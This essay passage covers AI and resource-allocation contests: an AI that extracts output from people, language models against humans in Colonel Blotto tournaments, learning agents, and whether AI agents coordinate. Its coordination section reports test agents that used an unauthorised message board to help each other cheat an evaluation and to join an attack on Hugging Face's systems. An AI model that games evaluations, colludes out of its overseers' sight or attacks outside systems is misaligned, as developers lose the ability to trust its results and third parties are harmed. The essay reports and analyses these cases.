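In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) drops this protection and considers an AI that is far stronger than people and gives their welfare no weight. The AI may still take less than it could if people can move to a rival AI's territory or will produce more for it later as a result. Suppose it can take either 100 units of people's output now and 20 in every later year, or 40 every year. Thompson's condition implies that it will take 40 every year if a unit next year is worth at least 0.75 of a unit today to it. Even an AI with only one chance to steal may have to compensate people in advance, because they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive.

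He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that cares little about the future. He expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. But even an immortal AI may prefer immediate gains if it can invest what it takes. In the example, an AI that takes everything now gains 60 units but loses 20 in every later year, so it would do this if its own projects returned more than 33 percent a year. An AI that grows quickly may therefore have the strongest reason to take everything at once.

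Thompson and Mohseni also use different standards. Mohseni's test is whether people are worse off than before AI. People whom an AI taxes every year may fail that test even though they have avoided Thompson's worst case. Thompson's argument holds only while the AI wants what people produce. He suggests that it will leave routine work to them because its own time is better spent elsewhere. If it wants the land and energy that people use, they can't protect themselves by refusing to work.

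## How AI systems play allocation contests

The shares calculated so far assume that competitors play well, but AI systems don't always play well. In three Colonel Blotto tournaments held in late 2025, people did better on average than large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. But the strongest models did better than the average person.

### People against language models

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, had entrants play presidential candidates. Two candidates each divide up to 100 whole campaign trips among nine states (the battlefields), and whoever wins more states wins the match. Each entrant submits a single allocation, which plays one match against every other allocation in the tournament. Because the budgets are equal, the tournaments don't directly measure the effect of a larger budget, but they do test how well people and models divide the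 trips they have.

The first tournament had 205 human entrants. The second added one allocation from each of several popular models, and the third matched 207 human allocations with 207 from 26 models. People took every top-ten place in all three tournaments. In the third, human allocations won an average of 4.63 states per match and model allocations won 4.37.

States per match is a misleading measure, though, because only the match result counts. Dagaev and colleagues list each model's average points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the human average can be calculated from these. The 414 allocations played 413 matches each, for a total of 85,491 points. The models' allocations earned 36,316.5 points, or about 175 each, which leaves about 238 for each human allocation.

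| Entrant | Average points | Part of the maximum of 413 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 294.1 | 71% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 290.5 | 70% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 276.9 | 67% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 267.5 | 65% |
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | 237.8 | 58% |
| *All human entrants* | 237.6 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 178.0 | 43% |
| *All models* | 175.4 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 67.3 | 16% |

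When people played against AI systems, they won about 53 percent of the states and 65 percent of the matches.

Four models beat the human average and a fifth equalled it. The four made 36 submissions, which averaged 282 points, but none reached the top ten, where the lowest score was 340. The average for all models was poor in large part because of small and old ones. Seven of the 26 models scored about half the human average or less.

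Models that reason at length before answering may have an advantage. A "thinking" version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 averaged 210 points, and another version averaged 129. But a thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3 Next averaged only 111. There were seven to nine submissions per model, so luck could account for some of the difference.

The human entrants were also atypical, as they were volunteers who had heard of the competition on YouTube or through the researchers' social networks, and more than half had a background in mathematics, science or computing. Both groups had some invalid entries, usually because people had exceeded the budget. The researchers removed these and replaced the models' ones with new entries from randomly chosen models, so some models appear more often than others.

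The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and each submission was a single answer to a prompt, with no practice matches and no program to run. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, repeated sampling or feedback might change the result. Nobody seems to have published a similar tournament with the leading models of 2026.

In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model writes a program that keeps an agent's moves legal. In one hard version of Blotto, every move was legal after a single round of improvement, though a legal allocation can still be a bad one.

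### Why the models' allocations were easy to beat

In the third tournament, 42.9 percent of the numbers that models assigned to states ended in 1, compared with 18.5 percent for people. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that models favor 11 because dividing 100 trips evenly among nine states gives about 11 each.

They sort the allocations by how many states get more than 11 trips.

| States with more than 11 trips | Human allocations | Model allocations |
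|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| 6 to 8 | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 48.3% | 18.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 26.5% | 13.0% |

The models' column adds up to only 72.5 percent. No player can put more than 11 trips on each of the nine states, since that would take at least 108 trips. The missing 27.5 percent of the models' allocations must therefore have put 11 or fewer on every state. These allocations left at least one trip unused, and they lose to any allocation with 12 or more trips on at least five states.

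Nearly half of the human allocations had exactly five such states. The winner of the first tournament chose 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13, won the second tournament with the same allocation, and came fourth in the third tournament. This allocation beats a rival who puts 11 trips on every state, because it wins the five states where it has 13 or more and loses only the other four. It also beats a rival who puts 12 on eight states and 4 on the ninth, because 13 is still more than 12.

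That rival would win eight states to one against 11 trips everywhere, but a large victory is worth no more than a narrow one in this tournament. This explains an apparent contradiction in the results. People who put more than 11 trips on seven or eight states won about 5.6 states per match in the third tournament, more than any other group. But they earned no more prize points than people with only one such state, according to a statistical analysis by Dagaev and colleagues, whereas those with five earned about 44 more. (The analysis just refers to "points", but the estimates are too small for match points. They fit the prize points, which only the top 100 places earned.)

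Large victories would matter in an ordinary Blotto contest, where every battlefield counts separately. The tournament results give a rough estimate of how much the models would lose there by being predictable. In the all-human tournament, allocations with seven strong states won 4.47 states per match. In the third tournament, where half of the opponents were models, human allocations of this type won 5.58. If these allocations did as well against people as before, they must have won about 6.7 of the nine states against models, or 74 percent. To win that share against a rival who plays the equilibrium strategy, a side would need almost twice the rival's budget. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 human allocations in the third tournament, and some people may have changed their plans.

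### A majority that relies on similar models

A group of competitors can be unpredictable even if none of them randomises. Suppose each member of a large group has a different fixed allocation, and a rival doesn't know which member it will meet. The rival then faces a probability distribution over allocations, as it would against a single opponent who chose one at random (a mixed strategy). The variety among the human entrants protected them in this way.

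If everyone in a majority asks the same model for an allocation, much of this protection disappears. The rival may be able to learn the distribution of their allocations without spying, by asking the model the same question many times. Knowing the distribution doesn't help the rival if the model draws from an equilibrium strategy. But if a large share of the answers put close to 11 on every state, the rival can choose an allocation that beats most of them.

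Using the same model also lets an opponent exploit one weakness against the whole majority. Suppose a 75 percent majority divides into three groups the size of the minority, and each group's model has a weakness. If the groups use copies of one model, the same allocation works against all three. If the models differ, the minority has to find three weaknesses, and an allocation that exploits one may do badly against the others. This problem remains even if the three groups compete in entirely different places, so it is separate from the loss that allies suffer when they waste units on the same battlefields.

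A model that can run programs could use the paired dice strategy, which takes a few lines of code, instead of inventing plausible numbers. The result would then depend on whether the model recognised the contest as a Blotto game, which is easier when the contest involves nine states and 100 trips than when it is a real market.

### The same model in different languages

The same model may play better for some groups than for others. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play each other, each reading the game in a different language. They used six games, eight languages and three small models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

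In this version of Blotto, each copy divides 20 units among three fields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round. Each language's score is the fraction of games it won minus the fraction it lost, averaged over all opposing languages. The final measure is the gap between the best and worst languages' scores, which can range from 0 to 2.

| Model | Gap in Blotto | Average gap over all six games |
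|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.48 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 | 1.28 | 0.56 |

A gap of 1.48 is very large. A model would have this gap if, for example, it won 87 percent of its games in its best language and 13 percent in its worst. Blotto had the largest average gap of the six games, even though an allocation consists only of numbers and field labels. Across all six games, English was each model's strongest language on average, and Hebrew was among the weakest.

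Part of the gap may have little to do with strategy. A model that submits an invalid allocation, such as one that doesn't add up to 20, gets a chance to correct it and loses the game if it fails. The games come from a collection called TextArena, and Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *TextArena* that results depend on how well a model understands the rules and the required format as well as on how well it plays. Cheng and colleagues analyse the models' errors in detail for four other games but not for Blotto, so it isn't clear how much of the Blotto gap comes from valid but poor allocations and how much from invalid ones.

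Letting the model reason in English was a partial remedy in other games. When Gemma played noughts and crosses in German, this recovered 89 percent of the difference between its German and English results.

These results may be relevant to the tournaments against people. The models in those tournaments had to explain their choices in Russian, and the paper prints its prompts as English translations, so the models probably read the rules in Russian too. Some might have scored higher in English. But Russian wasn't among the eight languages in the later study, and much larger models may be more consistent.

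A majority can rely on the copying argument only if all the groups can carry out a strategy equally well. If three groups with the same budget and the same model each work in a different language, one may play much worse than the others, and no one could predict this from their resources.

### Agents that learn by playing

Language models in these experiments had to rely on what they already knew to choose allocations. Other AI systems learn Blotto by playing it many times, and researchers have studied such systems for much longer.

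In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011), one learning agent has four regiments and the other has three, and they fight over two battlefields. Both gradually shift towards actions that have worked well, and their strategies converge to the equilibrium. The larger side has a majority of the regiments, but it is a single agent, so the experiment involves no coordination.

Real competitors may learn much less from each round. *Combinatorial Bandits for Sequential Learning in Colonel Blotto Games* (2019) considers a learner that faces one or more opponents and doesn't know what the battlefields are worth. After each round it learns only the total value it lost, not where it lost or what its opponents did, so it has to work out which allocations are good from the totals of many rounds.

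*Sampling Equilibria* (2022) gives an efficient learning method for two-player Blotto with unequal budgets. The method has *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average result becomes at least nearly as good as that of the best single allocation chosen with hindsight. Against any record of opposing allocations, some fixed allocation would have earned at least the equilibrium share. A side with 60 units against 40 on ten battlefields can therefore expect to average at least about two thirds of the prize in the long run, without computing the equilibrium first. It may do much worse while it is still learning, and it has no chance to learn if the contest happens only once.

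Noel (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents in Colonel Blotto*, trained an agent by rewarding it for good results. The agent easily beat a single opponent that chose allocations at random and still did quite well against several such opponents. Its best strategy against several was almost the opposite of its best strategy against one. Random opponents are weak, so these results are weak evidence of how the agent would do against a capable rival. But they suggest that an agent trained in two-player contests may need retraining before it competes against several opponents.

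A more recent system learned to use information about a larger rival. In the network game that Lv and Lei study, the smaller side has half as many units as the larger side and places them second, across 10 to 70 battlefields. On the largest networks, the trained system's initial placements earned 17 percent more than a simple rule that starts with the battlefields that take the fewest units to win. They earned 98 percent as much as the placements of a conventional optimisation program, and the system found them in a few thousandths of a second, while the program took more than 50 seconds.

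The speed could matter in a contest with many rounds, where a side that calculates too slowly can't use what it sees. But the larger side followed rules and never learned to hide or randomise its placements, and the experiment doesn't show what share of the prize the smaller side won. Lv and Lei report payoffs several times the total that their stated battlefield values allow, so the payoffs must be on a different scale, though they are still useful for comparing methods.

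### Whether AI agents coordinate

A majority of separate AI agents gains little from its size unless its members can act together. In July 2026, a large number of agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated through a shared message board it hadn't authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days in total.

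Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used the board to help one another cheat in the evaluation. About 700 joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They divided up research and passed unfinished work to one another, and some sacrificed their own attempts so that the rest could gain information.

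Large numbers of AI agents can therefore find one another, share knowledge and accept individual losses for a common purpose, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. This makes it less plausible that the lack of an organiser would stop them from forming a coalition.

But the incident was very different from a contest for resources. The agents had separate tasks, and one agent's success didn't reduce what was left for the others, so they had no prize to divide and little reason to desert. The 700 were a majority of the 1,200, but they weren't competing with the other 500, and no rival coalition was trying to predict their actions. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model may understand and trust one another more easily than agents from different developers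 would.

Agents with partly conflicting aims have done less well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a 2024 contest in which language-model agents met unfamiliar partners in situations such as negotiations and collective projects. The agents fell well short of cooperating reliably, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Dagaev and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues, in which language models did well in repeated games that rewarded self-interest but struggled in games that required coordination.

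The agents of 2026 are more capable than those of 2024, so it's unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from better models and how much from the situation. Members of a coalition competing for a fixed prize must be able to work together to beat outsiders and also to handle their opposing interests when they divide the winnings. They also need to keep some of their random draws secret, which is hard to do on a message board open to hundreds of agents.

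### How to test the copying bound

None of these studies pits a majority of AI agents, acting as a coalition, against a minority in a contest for a fixed prize. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive to run, because small games are enough.

The colour game with five players, in which those on the rarer colour split the prize, is a good first test because the answer is known. Three allies can secure exactly half the prize by dividing two to one between the colours, but they may fail to do so. Suppose the two outsiders take one colour each. If each ally tosses its own coin, all three choose the same colour a quarter of the time and get nothing, which lowers their average share to 37.5 percent. If the allies are copies of a model that always picks the first colour on the list, they always get nothing.

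The second game could be the multiplayer Blotto variant in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), in which every player divides the same number of coins among several fields. The paper uses Blotto partly because it is small enough to compute exactly how far a strategy is from equilibrium. The paper's version rewards winning the most fields, but for this test each player's share should be the fraction of fields won, with ties split. With ten coins and three fields, each player has 66 possible allocations and two outsiders have 2,211 different pairs of allocations, so a computer can check them all.

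The copying bound against two outsiders is one half for three allies, two thirds for four or five, and three quarters for six.

1. The outsiders commit to a mixed strategy. The experimenters tell the allies the probabilities but not the result of any draw.
2. A simple program plays the allies' part by copying in independent groups. Its average has to reach the bound, apart from chance, or else the experimenters have made a mistake, for instance by giving one player an advantage.
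3. AI agents replace the program, with instructions to maximise their combined share. With 1,000 independent rounds, the standard error of their average is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a shortfall of five points.
4. The experimenters repeat this with other outsider strategies, including the ones that are hardest to beat. A good result against weak outsiders would say nothing about what the allies can guarantee.

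To test a strategy that needs no observation, the experimenters would reverse the order so that the allies commit first. The computer would then look for the pair of outsider allocations that leaves the allies with the least. It would need the allies' actual distribution of play, which the experimenters could estimate by running the same agents many times.

Changing one condition at a time would separate the causes of any shortfall. Removing the allies' private channel would show how much depends on communication. Other tests could compare allies built on different models with copies of one model, and allies rewarded for their own share with allies rewarded jointly. If agents reach the bound under joint rewards but not under individual ones, the difficulty is holding the coalition together rather than finding a good plan.

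The experimenters could also give the outsiders a more capable model and stop telling the allies the outsiders' strategy. The allies would then have to find an equally good plan themselves, as Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption requires. Taylor's theorem doesn't guarantee the majority a share in that case, so a shortfall wouldn't contradict it. The shortfall would measure how much of the majority's guaranteed share depends on having AI systems as capable as the minority's.
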